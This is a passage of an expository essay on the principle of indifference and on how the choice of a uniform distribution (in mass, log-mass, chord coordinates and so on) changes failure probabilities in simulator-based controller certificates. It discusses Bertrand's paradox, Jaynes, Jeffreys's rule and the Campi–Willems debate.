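The unintended claims become stronger as the number of parameters grows. Stark's example is a vector θ in n dimensions whose length is at most 1. If the prior is uniform over this ball, the probability that the length exceeds 1 − ε is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With twenty dimensions, an analyst who knew only that the length was at most 1 becomes 88% sure that it is above 0.9. She could instead make the length uniform, but that would give 90% probability to an inner ball with only 12% of the volume.

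Independent uniform draws in a simulator behave similarly. If twenty parameters are each rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, at least one lies within 0.05 of a limit in 88% of draws. The average of the twenty, however, stays close to 0.5. Each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.289/√20, or 0.065, and lies within 0.13 of the center in 95% of draws.

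An engineer knows only that a delivery vehicle carries twenty parcels, each between 0.1 and 10 kg, so the total load can be anything from 2 to 200 kg. If she draws each parcel's mass uniformly and independently, 95% of her simulated loads are between about 76 and 126 kg. If she draws the masses log-uniformly instead, about 95% are between 21 and 65 kg. The two intervals do not overlap, although her knowledge of the parcels is the same in both cases.

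Suppose that the vehicle cannot stop in time with more than 150 kg on board. Under uniform sampling, this load occurs about once in 27,000 draws, so the controller has a 97.5% chance of completing 684 runs without a failure. But on some days all the parcels may come from one customer and have the same mass. If that common mass is uniform between 0.1 and 10 kg, the load exceeds 150 kg on a quarter of those days, even though each parcel's mass still has the same uniform distribution. By drawing the masses separately, the engineer assumed that they were independent, which she could not know from the twenty ranges.

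### What can 2% mean for a machine with one mass?

A cart on the factory floor has one fixed mass. The controller from the earlier example always fails if that mass is 0.105 kg and never fails if it is 3 kg. The simulated masses are random because a random number generator picked them, but nobody picked the real cart's mass that way.

Stark illustrates the difference with a group of 100 people, one of whom will die next year. If the group draws lots to decide who dies, each member has a 1% chance of dying. If someone is going to shoot the tallest member, the group's death rate is still 1%, but no member has a 1% chance of dying.

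The percentage can be read as a share of a fleet. A manufacturer that ships 10,000 carts with the same controller can interpret a violation probability of 2% as 200 carts that will fail. A change of coordinates then makes no difference, provided the engineer converts the fleet's distribution along with the parameter. The share of carts below 0.11 kg is the same whether she records their masses or the logarithms of their masses.

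On this reading, uniform sampling in mass is correct only if the fleet's masses are spread evenly in kilograms, which the engineer can check by weighing carts. Half the carts in such a fleet would weigh more than 5.05 kg, compared with 15% in a log-uniform fleet, so weighing twenty would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

The percentage can also be a frequency over operating conditions that change from trip to trip, such as the load or the wetness of the floor. It cannot be a frequency over trips for the mass of the cart's own body, which stays the same. If 2% of a fleet fails because of body mass, the same carts fail on every trip and the others on none.

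If there is only one cart, the engineer may mean 98% as her degree of belief that the controller will work on it. A belief about mass also determines a belief about log-mass, through the change-of-variables formula, and the violation probability stays the same. The two beliefs conflict only if she claims that both quantities are uniformly distributed. Consider a bet that pays $1,000 if the cart weighs less than 0.11 kg. Its fair price is $1.01 if mass is uniform and $20.70 if log-mass is uniform. Someone could buy the bet from her at the lower price and sell it back to her at the higher one, gaining $19.69 whatever the cart weighs.

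A uniform distribution is correct in this sense if it matches what the analyst believes, for instance if she would bet as readily on a mass between 1 and 2 kg as on one between 8 and 9 kg. The principle of indifference would require anyone who knew only the range to hold such a belief, but it doesn't specify which coordinate the distribution should be uniform in. Stark reports that he has never seen an analysis of real data in which the analyst seriously tried to quantify her own beliefs. In his experience, people choose priors because the priors simplify the calculation, are conventional, satisfy some invariance principle, seem uninformative or roughly match a population.

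He accepts that degrees of belief may work for personal decisions, such as how to bet one's own money, but a certificate usually has to convince somebody else. In the lecture notes, an analyst is 99.9% sure that the load on a structure is below a tenth of its breaking strength. This shows that she is confident, but an analyst with a different prior could be just as sure that the load is above nine tenths, and both would be describing their beliefs correctly. The conclusion would be much more persuasive if it held for every prior. For a certificate based on simulation alone, that would require a controller that never fails anywhere in the range.

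Simulated runs show how the controller behaves at a given mass but give no information about which mass the cart has. Bayesians often reply that the prior stops mattering with enough data, but more simulated runs don't have that effect. A better reply is that somebody has to decide whether to release the cart, and others can question her belief about its mass once she has stated it. That is a good reason to write down a prior, but it doesn't justify making the prior uniform.

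On the most modest reading, the percentage describes the result of a stated test. The engineer spreads her test cases evenly over masses from 0.1 to 10 kg, and the controller fails on 2% of that range, measured in kilograms. Uniform sampling is then correct by definition. A change of coordinates produces a different test, so the cart's 0.10%, 2.07% and 9.2% are each correct for a different test.

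Such a test can rank controllers, but the ranking may depend on the coordinate. Suppose one controller fails only on carts below 0.11 kg and another only on carts above 9.7 kg. If the test is uniform in mass, the first controller has the lower failure rate, 0.10% against 3.0%. If the test is uniform in log-mass, the first controller has the higher failure rate, 2.07% against 0.66%.

### Campi and Willems on randomization

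Control theorists argued over these questions in 2010, when Marco Campi published *Why is resorting to fate wise?*, a defense of randomized algorithms, and Jan Willems wrote a reply. Campi's case also appears in *Randomization in Systems and Control*, slides by Campi, Carè and colleagues. An ordinary algorithm succeeds if it is correct in all situations. Campi proposes to call an algorithm successful with probability p if, in every situation, it is correct with probability at least p. Randomized algorithms can solve, in this sense, some problems that no deterministic algorithm can.

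His main example, simplified here, is an estimation problem. An engineer wants to know θ and can measure y = θu + n, where she chooses the input u as +1 or −1 and n is noise. She assumes only that the noise does not depend on her choice. If she follows a fixed pattern of inputs, the noise might happen to match the pattern and shift every estimate the same way.

If she tosses a coin for each input, then uy = θ + un, and the error un is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the noise is. The probability that six measurements all err in the same direction is at most 2/64, so the interval from the smallest uy to the largest contains θ with probability at least about 97%. Campi's version uses averages of the measurements, and its interval shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

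According to the slides, the probability P in such a result exists in the algorithm, whereas a Bayesian probability Q is meant to describe reality and may describe it badly. In a scenario certificate, β is the same kind of probability as Campi's P. It holds wherever the controller's failures lie, because the engineer actually drew the samples at random.

The same defense does not apply to ε, because the violation probability has no value until the engineer chooses P. By contrast, when she uses random points to compute an integral, another of Campi's examples, the integral has a definite value before she samples anything. According to the slides, the compensator described earlier keeps the output variance below 1.16 for all plants "but a small fraction (1%)". The size of that fraction depends on which quantities Campi and his coauthors drew uniformly.

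In *Probability in Control?*, Willems accepts randomization in cryptography, game theory and the computation of integrals, but objects to using probability to describe an uncertain machine. He says engineers who use probability to mean a frequency should explain what in the physics keeps that frequency stable, and those who use it to mean a degree of belief should explain where its detailed numbers come from. He suspects that many use probability as "a panacea for uncertainty", to turn a physical problem into a mathematical one.

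Willems applies this to a passage in which Campi explains a "Bayesian" probability as how often one system occurs compared with others. He points out that this is a frequency rather than a belief. Campi's explanation also assumes a designer who needs one controller for a whole family of machines and knows how common each kind is, but cannot measure the machine in front of her. Willems struggled to think of a convincing example. Mass-produced carts seem to be one, since a manufacturer can weigh a sample and still find it too expensive to tune every controller separately. The objection is much harder to answer for a single prototype, because the engineer could weigh it.

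Willems also argues that robust stability means stability for every possible parameter value, so a probability of stability is of little use to a designer who wants robustness. But some designers would accept a few failures in return for better performance. *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (Garatti and Campi, 2013) describes this trade-off, in which lowering the guaranteed probability improves the performance that the design can achieve. To judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, however, a designer has to know what the lost probability means outside the simulator.

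Willems prefers methods that need no probability. The Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a changing signal from noisy measurements, is usually derived by assuming random noise with known statistics. An engineer can derive the same formulas by finding the disturbance and starting state that explain the measurements with the smallest sum of squares. She then has to defend the sum of squares as a design choice, but she makes no claim about how the noise arises.

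As a compromise, Willems suggests reading a certificate as a guarantee of good performance under benchmark conditions, which need not resemble the conditions of use or even be possible in the real world. For example, an error-correcting code may come with a guarantee that it recovers messages with up to a certain percentage of errors. Read this way, a simulator certificate is a pass rate on a stated test, and its sampling distribution needs no physical source because the engineer chose it. The engineer gives up any claim about how often the real cart will fail. She also has to justify spreading the tests evenly in kilograms, and a customer who mostly uses light carts could reasonably ask for a different benchmark.

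## Why does ignorance not single out one uniform distribution?

Mathematicians applied the principle of indifference to games of chance long before anyone applied it to an unknown mass. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are equally possible, by which he meant that we are equally undecided about them. John Maynard Keynes, who credited the rule to Jacob Bernoulli, gave it its present name in 1921 and stated it as the rule that alternatives are equally probable if there is no known reason to prefer one to another.

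### A finite list of cases

A die has six faces, however they are labeled. If an observer knows nothing that distinguishes one face from another, swapping the labels on two faces leaves her information unchanged, so it should leave her probabilities unchanged too. Only assigning 1/6 to each face meets this condition for every swap. Replacing the numbers on the faces with their squares would only relabel the same six cases, so each face would still have probability 1/6.

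Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, notes that we make sure dice are perfect cubes and roll them with vigor, which gives the faces equal chances whether or not anyone is ignorant of the outcome. If a die is loaded, an observer who doesn't know which face the maker favored will still give each face 1/6 on the first roll, but the frequencies over many rolls will differ from 1/6. The success of the principle of indifference with fair dice is therefore weak evidence that it turns ignorance into correct frequencies.

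Even with a finite list of cases, the principle of indifference can give different probabilities depending on how people divide the cases. Keynes imagined someone who knows nothing about the populations of countries. By the principle, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But someone who starts with the British Isles and France as the two alternatives will call them equally likely. Keynes proposed forbidding the use of the principle wherever one of the alternatives can be split into smaller ones of the same kind.

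Keynes applied the remedy to an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportion. Suppose there are four balls. If every number of black balls from zero to four is equally likely, the probability of exactly two black balls is 1/5. If each of the 16 possible colorings is equally likely, the probability is 6/16, because six colorings have two black balls. Keynes accepted only the second answer, because "two black balls" splits into six colorings and "one black ball" into four.

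The choice of uniform distribution also determines whether drawing one ball from the urn changes the probabilities for the next. After a black ball is drawn, the probability that the next is black stays at 1/2 if all colorings are equally likely, but rises to 2/3 if all numbers of black balls are equally likely. The engineer who sampled the masses of twenty parcels independently made the same choice as Keynes, so in her simulator she would learn nothing about the other nineteen parcels by weighing one.

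### Bertrand's chord

Keynes's remedy needs cases that nobody can split further, and a continuous quantity has none. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had already given an example of the problem in 1889. He asked for the probability that a randomly drawn chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

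Let the circle have radius 1. The sides of the triangle are then 1/2 from the center, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance r from the center is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three ways to draw the chord.

**Random endpoints.** Suppose one endpoint of the chord is fixed and the other is chosen uniformly along the circumference. The angle between the chord and the tangent at the fixed endpoint is then uniform between 0° and 180°. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when this angle is between 60° and 120°, which has probability 1/3.

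If we fix the chord's direction and pick its distance r from the center uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that r is below 1/2 is 1/2.

**Random midpoint.** Every point of the disk except the center is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so we can choose a chord by picking its midpoint uniformly over the area of the disk. The chord is longer than the side if the midpoint falls within a distance of 1/2 from the center. That inner disk has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

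Cufaro Petroni writes out the pair of coordinates that each procedure treats as uniform and shows that if one pair is uniform, the other two are not. The answer depends only on r, so it is enough to compare the distributions of r. With random endpoints, r is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle, so arcsin r is uniform. With a random midpoint, the probability that r is below x is the area ratio x², so r² is uniform.

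| Procedure | Quantity drawn uniformly | Function of r that is uniform | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | angle with the tangent | arcsin r | 1/3 |
| Random distance | distance from the center | r | 1/2 |
| Random midpoint | position in the disk | r² | 1/4 |

So the chord problem has the same structure as the cart whose engineers sampled m, ln m or 1/m. Bertrand's three procedures are also not the only ones possible. If the length of the chord is uniform between 0 and 2, the probability drops to 1 − √3/2, or 13%. Rowbottom (2013), in *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, compares drawing a chord to cutting a cake and argues that none of Bertrand's procedures covers all the possible cuts. He thinks this makes the paradox harder for defenders of the principle to solve.

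Cufaro Petroni argues that a computer simulation cannot settle which uniform distribution is correct, because the programmer has to decide which coordinates are uniform before the program draws any chords. The simulation would then return the answer implied by that choice.

He finds the same ambiguity in Buffon's needle, a much older problem that textbooks usually present as having one answer. The problem is to find the probability that a needle of length 1, dropped on a floor with parallel lines 1 apart, crosses a line. If the needle's angle and the position of its center are uniform, the probability is 2/π, about 64%. If instead the distances of its two ends from a line are jointly uniform over all the values they can take, the probability is 50%.

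### A quantity and a function of it

Keynes's next example, which he took from the German philosopher Johannes von Kries, uses an ordinary physical parameter instead of chords and needles. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance, its volume per unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. By the principle, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. The density is the reciprocal of the specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to be above 2/3 as below. A density above 2/3 means a specific volume below 1.5, so the principle now splits the probability evenly at a specific volume of 1.5 instead of 2.

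The two conclusions contradict each other. If the specific volume has probability 1/2 of lying between 1 and 2, and also probability 1/2 of lying between 1 and 1.5, then it has probability 0 of lying between 1.5 and 2. But that interval is a quarter of the range of specific volumes, so the principle also gives it a probability of 1/4.

Keynes attributed the problem to the way we measure. Substances have a definite order from most to least compact, and both volume and density preserve that order. But equal steps in one are unequal steps in the other, so neither scale establishes which steps along the order are equal. Physicists can safely use whichever scale is convenient, but applying the principle of indifference requires knowing which intervals are equal.

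A. Nitsche, a contemporary of von Kries, proposed counting the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish and treating them as equally probable. Keynes answered that we often don't know how many there are, and that counting them may only give us one more conventional scale. Measuring instruments support his second objection. If a balance is accurate to 5 grams at every load, its intervals are equal steps in kilograms and give a uniform distribution over mass. If it is accurate to 1% of the load, its intervals are equal ratios and give a log-uniform distribution.

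The wine and water problem has received the most attempts at a solution. Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, trace it to Richard von Mises in 1928 and use numbers from a later paper by Jeffrey Mikkelson. A liquid contains only wine and water, and the ratio w of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. The problem is to find the probability that w is at most 2.

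| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Probability that w is at most 2 |
|---|---|
| ratio of wine to water | 62.5% |
| position along the curve that plots w against 1/w | 76.4% |
| wine as a share of the whole liquid | 83.3% |
| ratio of water to wine | 93.75% |

Each of these figures except 62.5% has a published defender. Mikkelson gets 83.3% by distinguishing primary facts from derivative ones. Burock objects that this adds unacknowledged information, and gets 76.4% by considering the ratio and its inverse together. Gerville-Réache accepts that the problem has many solutions but prefers 93.75%. Parker and Jeynes use an entropy argument to reach another answer, 81.6%.

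Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns a share of 30% into one of 70%, and turns w into 1/w. A uniform distribution over Mikkelson's share stays uniform under this swap, but a uniform distribution over w does not. That is a good reason to prefer the share to either ratio, but it doesn't single out the share, because a uniform distribution over ln w also stays uniform, and it gives 81.5%.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how probable it is that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. If edge length is uniform, the answer is 1/2. Someone told instead that the faces have areas of up to 4 cm² will treat area as uniform and answer 1/4, and someone told that the volumes go up to 8 cm³ will treat volume as uniform and answer 1/8. All three have the same information about the same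 cubes. Because iron has a nearly fixed density, the third person is effectively treating mass as uniform. Weisberg's introductory video *Bertrand's Paradox* begins with a simpler factory that makes squares.

The factory closely resembles the engineer's situation because each of these cases involves an unknown quantity and a smooth function of it: v and 1/v, w and its inverse or the share w/(1 + w), the edge and its cube, r and r². Anyone who knows the range of one can calculate the range of the other, so neither person is better informed. Measurements would show which distribution is right, as with a fleet of carts, but the principle of indifference was supposed to supply a probability before anyone measured.

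### Is the principle inconsistent, or is the question incomplete?

Van Fraassen concluded that the principle fails because it does not assign a unique probability. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, examined the main attempts to rescue it and agreed, holding that the chord problem still refutes it. The contradiction over specific volume supports this verdict. The principle applies whenever we have no reason to prefer one alternative to another, and that condition holds for equal intervals of volume and for equal intervals of density. The resulting conclusions cannot both be true, so the principle is inconsistent as stated.

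Norton draws a more limited lesson in another paper, which Parker and Jeynes quote. If we are ignorant enough, there are so many ways to be indifferent that the resulting equalities conflict with the addition rule for probabilities. We can assign equal probabilities only if we already know enough to pick the right division into cases. Keynes avoided the conflict by denying that every probability has a numerical value. On his view, someone who knows only the range of a specific volume may have no number to assign to the probability that it lies between 1 and 1.5.

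Bertrand himself wrote that no one can assign such probabilities until the question is more precise, and that choosing at random among infinitely many cases is not a sufficient instruction. Cufaro Petroni takes the same view, on which the three answers correctly answer three different questions. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, express this mathematically. They define labelling invariance, roughly the requirement that renaming the possible outcomes turns one uniform distribution into another, and they read Bertrand's problem as a proof that this requirement fails. Probability theory does not assume labelling invariance, so its failure does not create a contradiction in the theory.

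One can make the question precise by naming a physical procedure. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, calls this the easy problem. A stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles thrown onto its edge give 1/3, and one pebble thrown inside it gives 1/4, provided the coordinates describing each throw are uniform. That condition matters because a person can throw a stick in many ways, some of which favor the center. The hard problem, in his terms, is to determine what "at random" means once we know the object.

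This verdict gives up what made the principle of indifference attractive. Laplace's rule was meant for people who don't know how an outcome came about. If they must first find out the procedure, their probabilities rest mostly on that knowledge and little on indifference. An engineer who states that her simulator draws mass uniformly in kilograms has completed the question, but only for simulated carts.

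Giving the procedures equal weight does not settle the answer, because the average depends on which procedures we include. Bertrand's three answers average 13/36, about 36%. Adding a chord whose length is uniformly distributed lowers the average to 30%, and there is no end to the procedures we might add. Sassoli de Bianchi, who disputes the conclusion, reports a more general objection from Shackel: averaging over all distributions requires a probability distribution over distributions. There are infinitely many of these, none is recognizably the uniform one, and they give different answers, so the paradox returns one level up, and being indifferent between them only moves it up another level.

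For a few questions the procedure hardly matters. Henri Poincaré considered a wheel with many narrow compartments in alternating colors, and showed that each color comes up about half the time for any smooth distribution of the stopping point. For the same reason, failures scattered in thin strips across the cart's mass range have nearly the same probability in every coordinate. Keynes objected that assuming a smooth distribution already assumes that each compartment is about as probable as its neighbor. But this assumption is much weaker than uniformity over the whole range, and an engineer may be able to defend it.

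Shackel has since changed his position. His book *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024) ends with a solution that he places in the spirit of Bertrand's. The solution keeps the principle of indifference, but a more general principle about rational belief limits it to fewer questions. He still seems pessimistic about repairs based on symmetry, since he titles the chapter on them "The Forlorn Hope".

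### What indifference does settle

One can also keep the principle everywhere by accepting that it often constrains probabilities very little. *The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2024) builds a formal logic in which the principle can be stated exactly. Suppose that exchanging some of the names in a set of assumptions produces an equivalent set. The principle then requires only that the probability of any statement stay the same when its names are exchanged in the same way.

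For a coin or a die, this symmetry requirement gives each outcome equal probability. For a point on a rod whose two ends we cannot tell apart, it requires only that the distribution look the same from either end, so the distribution may favor the middle or both ends. For a point on a circle, every rotation leaves our assumptions unchanged, and only the uniform distribution stays the same under all of them. Having infinitely many possibilities is therefore not enough to cause Bertrand's difficulty, because a circle has infinitely many points but also enough symmetry to determine the distribution.

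Bertrand's chord problem has the rotational symmetry of the circle, but no symmetry relates chords near the center to chords near the edge. Swanson proves that the principle therefore allows every answer from 0 to 1. For any p in that range, there is a distribution of midpoints that gives no single point positive probability and puts probability p within 1/2 of the center. Rotating the whole figure through a uniformly random angle produces a distribution that favors no direction, as the principle requires. The rotation does not change any chord's distance from the center, so the probability of a longer chord is still p.

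Giving equal probability to equal areas or equal lengths as well would make this version of the principle stronger, but it would require choosing which areas or lengths, and that choice led to the contradictions. The physicist E. T. Jaynes instead required symmetry in the circle's size and position as well as its orientation, and got 1/2.

When the only assumption about a number c is that it lies between 0 and 1, Swanson finds that the principle does not constrain its distribution. If he also defines d as 1 − c, the principle requires the distribution of c to be symmetric about 1/2. If he instead defines d by exchanging the numbers below 1/3 with those above it, the principle requires c to fall below 1/3 half the time.

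According to Swanson, a definition can change a probability because it changes the problem. The new assumptions describe two numbers, each of which is the same function of the other, but don't identify which was the original. The symmetry comes from losing that information.

The wine-and-water problem fits this pattern. If we cannot tell which liquid is which, w and 1/w are interchangeable, so w is at most 1 with probability 1/2. The probability that w is at most 2 can then be anything from 1/2 to 1. Michael Deakin reviewed the published solutions and concluded that the problem allows any answer in exactly that interval.

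The cart's mass in kilograms and its reciprocal also cover the same range, from 0.1 to 10. Someone who could not tell which of the two was the mass would have to treat them alike, putting half the probability below 1. That person could still give the controller's failure set, from 0.1 to 0.11 kg, any probability from zero to one half. The engineer knows which number is the mass, so she can't use even that symmetry.

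## Can symmetry or information theory supply a neutral distribution?

Jaynes thought that philosophers had abandoned the principle of indifference too quickly, and pointed out in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that it had also produced correct predictions. James Clerk Maxwell used it in the nineteenth century to work out how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. His answer seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

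Jaynes proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead of to events. Two people with the same information about their problems should assign the same probabilities. The answer must therefore be symmetric under changes to any detail the problem leaves unspecified. For example, a question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer can't depend on that order. The changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one form its transformation group.

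### Straws, darts and falling sticks

Bertrand's chord question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. Jaynes imagined throwing long straws onto a floor and required the distribution of chords to stay the same when any of these changes. Swanson proved that rotational symmetry alone permits every answer, so choosing among them depends on the requirements for size and position.

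For size, Jaynes compared the circle with a smaller one that has the same center. A straw that crosses both makes two chords with the same midpoint, and the distribution of midpoints must be the same in both circles after rescaling. In a circle of radius 1, this requires the probability of a midpoint within r of the center to be r^q for some positive q. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is within 1/2 of the center, which has probability (1/2)^q. A random distance from the center corresponds to q = 1 and a random midpoint to q = 2, but random endpoints fit no value of q.

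For position, Jaynes moved the circle slightly to one side. A straw that crosses both the old circle and the new one has a different midpoint in each, and the two midpoint distributions match only if q = 1, which makes the answer 1/2. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction.

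Jaynes also explained why the experiment should come out this way. If the straws followed any other distribution on one circle, their distribution on a neighboring circle would be different, and a thrower who can barely hit a circle lacks the skill to produce that difference.

That is a good argument about thrown straws, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by changing how the chord is chosen. In one version, the straw pivots on a dart. Wherever the dart lands inside the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the chord's midpoint. Moving the circle then changes the chord but leaves its midpoint at the same spot on the floor, whereas a thrown straw stays where it is and the chord's midpoint changes. With the dart, the circle's position makes no difference only if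 the darts are spread evenly over the floor, which means q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

Drory gets 1/3 by standing a pointed stick upright on the edge of the circle and letting it fall. The circle can move only in ways that keep the foot of the stick on its edge, and this symmetry makes every direction of fall equally likely. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side. With Jaynes's answer of 1/2, the expected number would have been about 181.

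Drory concludes that one must choose a procedure before writing down what a symmetry requires. Jaynes made that choice when he replaced drawing a chord with throwing a straw. Drory still finds the method useful once the procedure is fixed. For example, throwing a straw doesn't directly select a chord's midpoint, so it isn't obvious which quantity should be uniform, but the symmetries determine it.

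An engineer with a simulator is in a worse position than Jaynes. Her random number generator samples from whatever distribution she enters, and she doesn't know the process that determined the real cart's mass.

### Averaging over every distribution

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, accept that the question must first specify what is thrown. They then try to remove the remaining ambiguity by averaging over all the ways of throwing it. For a stick, they divide its possible positions into n equal cells and consider every density that is constant on some of the cells and zero on the rest. There are 2ⁿ − 1 of these densities, and their average is uniform for every n. This "universal average" reproduces Bertrand's three answers, one each for a stick, two pebbles and one pebble.

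Shackel objected that such averaging only moves the paradox up a level. Sassoli de Bianchi replied in October 2026 that no unique way of averaging is needed. Suppose someone picks a distribution at random by a method that is unaffected by cutting the range into equal cells and reordering them. Each cell then receives the same probability on average, so the average distribution is uniform. Infinitely many methods meet this condition and they all give the same average, so the regress stops at the first step.

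The result still depends on how the mass range is divided into cells. The universal average gives the cart controller a failure probability of 0.10% if the cells have equal width in kilograms, and 2.07% if they have equal width in log-mass.

Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no averaging method can avoid this. Suppose a distribution on the range from 0 to 2 stays the same under every reordering of pieces, even when the pieces are stretched or compressed. Reordering equal pieces already forces it to be uniform. Compressing the lower half of the range into the interval from 0 to 1/2, and stretching the upper half to fill the rest, puts half of the probability in that interval. A uniform distribution gives it only a quarter, so no distribution can meet the condition.

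He concedes this point to Shackel. Indifference always presupposes a notion of size, and *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), his companion paper, adds that this notion "has to be supplied independently." He doesn't think the notion is arbitrary, because the physics of the thrown object can determine it. For straight lines in a plane, only one measure of size, up to a constant factor, stays the same under all shifts and rotations, and it gives Jaynes's answer of 1/2. A simulator parameter would have a neutral distribution in this sense if its physics determined a similar invariant measure.

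### Where symmetry works

The orientation of an object does have such a measure. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know which way a satellite's antenna points describes its direction by a polar angle between 0° and 180° from some axis and a second angle around that axis. If she draws both angles uniformly, on average 20/180, or 11%, of her directions fall within 10° of a pole, although these two caps make up only 1 − cos 10°, or 1.5%, of the sphere's area. If she chose another axis, her draws would cluster around two other points, even though nothing about the satellite had changed.

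Only one distribution over directions on a sphere stays the same under every rotation, and it gives equal areas equal probability. A tester can sample from it by drawing the azimuth uniformly around the full circle and the cosine of the polar angle uniformly between −1 and 1.

The satellite's full orientation, which includes its rotation around the antenna, also has exactly one rotation-invariant distribution. Turning the satellite around a random axis by an angle drawn uniformly between 0° and 180° produces a different distribution. Half of those draws lie within 90° of the starting orientation, compared with 18% under the rotation-invariant distribution.

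Symmetry determines a single rotation-invariant distribution over orientations, because some rotation carries any orientation into any other and the set of orientations has finite total size. But this distribution is appropriate only if the engineer has no information that favors a direction. Gravity makes parcels on a conveyor belt lie mostly on their largest faces, so this distribution would describe them badly.

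### Mass and friction

For mass, the obvious symmetry is a change of units. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, uses a similar one for the rate of a random process, which two observers measure with clocks that run at different speeds. Applied to mass, his argument compares an engineer who works in kilograms with one whose numbers are all a times larger. If both are completely ignorant of the scale, they should use the same density f. They must also give the same probability to the same short interval of masses, so

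f(m) = a f(am).

Setting m = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. Since a can be any positive number, the density is proportional to 1/m, so the distribution is log-uniform.

Without endpoints, however, this density has an infinite total, because every tenfold range of masses contributes ln 10 and there are infinitely many such ranges between zero and infinity. The engineer has to choose the limits herself, and the failure probability is sensitive to the lower one. The cart controller fails for every mass below 0.11 kg. If she lowers the bottom of the range from 0.1 to 0.01 kg, the failure probability rises from 2.07% to 35% under log-uniform sampling and from 0.10% to 1.0% under uniform sampling.

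Adding limits also weakens the argument from units. An engineer who knows that the mass is between 0.1 and 10 kg already knows something about its scale. For an engineer working in pounds, the same limits are about 0.22 and 22, so the two need not use the same function f. A distribution that is uniform in kilograms between the first pair of limits is also uniform in pounds between the second pair, so it passes the test of changing units as well as the log-uniform distribution does.

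Jaynes replies that complete ignorance is an idealization, like a point in geometry, and that the 1/m form should still hold within the range that expresses our ignorance. This seems reasonable for an unidentified object that could weigh a gram or a ton, but it is less convincing for a cart with design drawings and a controller tuned to a particular mass.

A friction coefficient is the ratio of two forces, so changing units does not change its value and imposes no condition on its distribution. For a robot with unknown mass m and friction coefficient μ, the argument from units therefore gives a density of k(μ)/m, where k can be any function of μ. Jaynes likewise gets an arbitrary function when he uses only one of the two symmetries in a two-parameter problem. He also warns that being positive is not enough to justify giving a quantity a log-uniform distribution.

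Friction can also be described by the slope angle at which a block starts to slide. The tangent of this angle is μ. If the angle is uniform, the vehicle from the earlier braking example fails to stop in time with probability 4.3%, compared with 3.4% when μ is uniform. Rotational symmetry does not justify choosing a uniform angle, because gravity makes steep and shallow slopes physically different.

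Some dimensionless quantities do have a useful symmetry. For an unknown probability of success θ, Jaynes imagined a population with conflicting beliefs about θ and required that a new piece of evidence leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. The result is a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), whose integral is again infinite. The derivation works because Bayes's theorem determines how evidence changes a probability, and no such rule applies to friction. Jaynes himself suggested that his method fails for the wine-and-water problem because the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution has all the required symmetries.

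### Jeffreys's rule

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that uses a measurement of the parameter instead of a symmetry. Let p(y|θ) be the probability density of a reading y when the parameter is θ. The Fisher information,

I(θ) = E[(∂ ln p(y|θ)/∂θ)²],

measures how well a reading distinguishes θ from values close to it. Jeffreys's rule makes the density of θ proportional to √I(θ).

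The rule gives the same distribution in every coordinate. If φ = g(θ), the chain rule gives ∂ ln p/∂θ = g′(θ) ∂ ln p/∂φ. Squaring and averaging both sides gives I(θ) = g′(θ)² I(φ), and therefore

√I(θ) = |g′(θ)| √I(φ).

The factor |g′(θ)| is the one in the change-of-variables formula, so one engineer can apply the rule to mass and another to log-mass, and they will get the same distribution and the same failure probability. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents this invariance, which uniform sampling lacks, as the motive for the rule.

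However, the result depends on the measurement. Suppose that a sensor would read s(θ) without noise, and that its noise is normally distributed with a constant standard deviation σ. Then I(θ) = s′(θ)²/σ², so the density is proportional to |s′(θ)|. The rule therefore makes the sensor's noise-free reading uniform. The cart's mass could be measured in at least three ways:

| Measurement | Fisher information | Uniform quantity | Failure probability |
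|---|---|---|---|
| weight, constant noise | constant | m | 0.10% |
| acceleration under a known force, constant noise | proportional to 1/m⁴ | 1/m | 9.2% |
| acceleration under a known force, noise proportional to the reading | proportional to 1/m² | ln m | 2.07% |

A force of 1 newton accelerates carts of 0.10 and 0.11 kg at 10 and 9.1 m/s², and carts of 5 and 10 kg at 0.2 and 0.1 m/s². If the measurement noise is constant, the two light carts are much easier to tell apart than the two heavy ones. The rule therefore gives 9.2% of the probability to the 10-gram interval between the light carts and 1.0% to the 5-kilogram interval between the heavy ones. If the noise is proportional to the reading, only ratios matter, and the heavy carts are easier to tell apart than the light ones.

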